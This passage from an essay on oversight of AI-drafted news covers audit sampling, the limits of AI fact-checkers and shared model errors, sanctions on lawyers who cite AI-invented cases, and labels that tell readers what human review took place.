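A newspaper can pass the audit and still do a lot of harm. If it publishes 10,000 AI-drafted articles a year, a limit of 1% allows up to 100 with serious errors. An average can also hide a high error rate in a dangerous category. If only 15 of the 300 audited articles accuse someone of wrongdoing, they are too few to show much about the error rate for accusations, so the newspaper should audit those articles separately or keep checking each one.

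### AI fact-checkers

Software could do much of this checking at almost no cost per article, if it were accurate enough. Axios built a tool to help reporters submit cleaner copy and wants it to check facts too. Its head of standards, Eileen O'Reilly, told CJR in July 2026 that the tool still missed errors and sometimes flagged correct statements as wrong, though Axios was "getting much closer". Even the best system in Litvak's test missed more than a quarter of the planted errors.

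Retrieving documents before answering reduces AI tools' hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that work this way. Those figures describe older products, and today's models are considerably stronger.

A more lasting worry is that a model checking the text may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one widely used set of test results, two language models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a model invents the contractor's fine because such details are common in stories about builders, another model trained on similar text may fail to flag it for the same reason.

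An AI checker can help or hurt an editor, as the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, shows. Working alone, she caught 12 of the false claims and missed eight. Suppose a checker first removes 70% of them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, six are left, and at her usual catch rate of 60% she misses two or three. If the checker instead shares the writer's blind spots on half of the 20 and finds 70% of the rest, it removes seven and leaves 13. She then misses about five, which is still better than working alone. But if she relaxes because the software has already checked the draft, and her catch rate falls to 20%, she misses ten or eleven of those 13, which is worse than having no checker.

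A newspaper can avoid much of this by asking the software only to look for each of the article's claims in the press release. A model asked whether the claim about the fine is true may draw on the same faulty patterns that produced it. The software should show the editor which sentences have no source, but it should not put green ticks beside the others.

### Whether penalties make people check

Newspapers could also punish editors who approve false copy. Lawyers are the best test of this idea, because courts have spent more than three years penalising them for citing cases that AI invented. A lawyer's signature is also supposed to mean more than an editor's approval, since in American federal courts it certifies that the lawyer has made reasonable enquiries. Invented cases are also unusually easy to catch, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists.

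Penalties vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026, partly for dishonesty about citing four invented cases and partly for other violations.

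Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these cases. It listed 129 around the end of May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison suspected that publicity about the first famous case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, an assumption he later called naive (Willison, 2025).

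These numbers are running totals, so they would keep rising even if the problem were shrinking. The rate of new entries is a better guide, and it rose from about one a day in May 2025 to about five a day between June and October 2026. But that rate also depends on how many people use AI to write court filings and how many fakes the courts notice, so the increase may reflect a failure of deterrence but doesn't prove one.

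Suppose lawyers make 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts catch a fifth of those. That adds 40 entries to the database. The next year lawyers make 100,000 such filings, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts catch half. The database gains 250 entries, about six times as many, even though each filing is a quarter as likely to contain an invented case.

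Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, also has limits. It mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. Many of the parties represent themselves and have no licence to lose. Rulings arrive months after the filings, so some recent entries involve people who had not heard of the latest penalties when they filed. A better test would be to draw a random sample of filings from each year and look up every citation. Researchers could also compare courts before and after they introduce a rule like the one UNC Law Library describes, which requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

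There is some evidence that penalties and rewards change behaviour. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who received payment and immediate feedback rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers. A dismissal can also influence other newsrooms. The *Wisconsin State Journal* fired a journalist whose story included a business, an owner and a quotation that AI had made up. Matthew DeFour of Wisconsin Watch, another news organisation in the state, told CJR that the firing had increased interest in its own AI committee.

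A Delaware case shows how hard it is to decide whom to punish. Three lawyers represented a client whose brief contained AI-generated authorities. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court who works with an outside team. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

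Sparing him seems fair, since he had the least opportunity to check and, of the people in these cases, is most like the editor with eleven items waiting. But if late arrival is always an excuse, approvers have less reason to insist on receiving work in time. A newspaper could instead penalise whoever sent the copy too late to check, and penalise the editor only if she had the time and power to refuse it. Otherwise she may start adding a line to every item certifying that she has verified it, which takes no longer than clicking "approve".

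### Telling readers what someone actually did

Readers can't see any of these arrangements unless the newspaper describes them. Schori believes that most people don't care which tools a newsroom uses, but do want to know whether a journalist makes the bigger decisions and who is responsible. Cynthia Tu of the Minnesota newsroom Sahan Journal told CJR that its readers react more negatively when it mentions using AI without explaining how and why. These are impressions from two newsrooms, but they suggest that a specific statement is better than a vague one.

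Three short statements that a newspaper might print under an AI-drafted article promise quite different things.

| Statement | What the newspaper must have done | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Read by an editor" | A person read the whole final text | Any false claim that sounded plausible |
| "Facts checked" | A person compared every factual claim in this article with a source | Errors in the source, and errors the checker missed |
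| "System audited" | People thoroughly checked a random sample of articles from the same tool | Anything in this article, if it was not in the sample |

"Facts checked" is the strongest promise about a particular article, and only fact-checking clearly meets the European Commission's standard for human review. The label should name the source. "System audited" helps readers judge how much to trust the tool in general. It needs a date, a sample size and a result, such as "300 articles checked in October 2026, no serious errors found", and the newspaper should remove it when the model changes.

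"Read by an editor" is the easiest statement to make honestly, but it is also the most easily misunderstood, because many readers will assume the editor checked the article too. A newspaper could prevent this by printing "read by an editor, who did not check the facts". That would have been accurate for the roofing item, but few newspapers would want to print it above a sentence accusing a local firm of safety breaches. An editor who had to choose between printing that line and spending five minutes reading the press release would probably read the press release.
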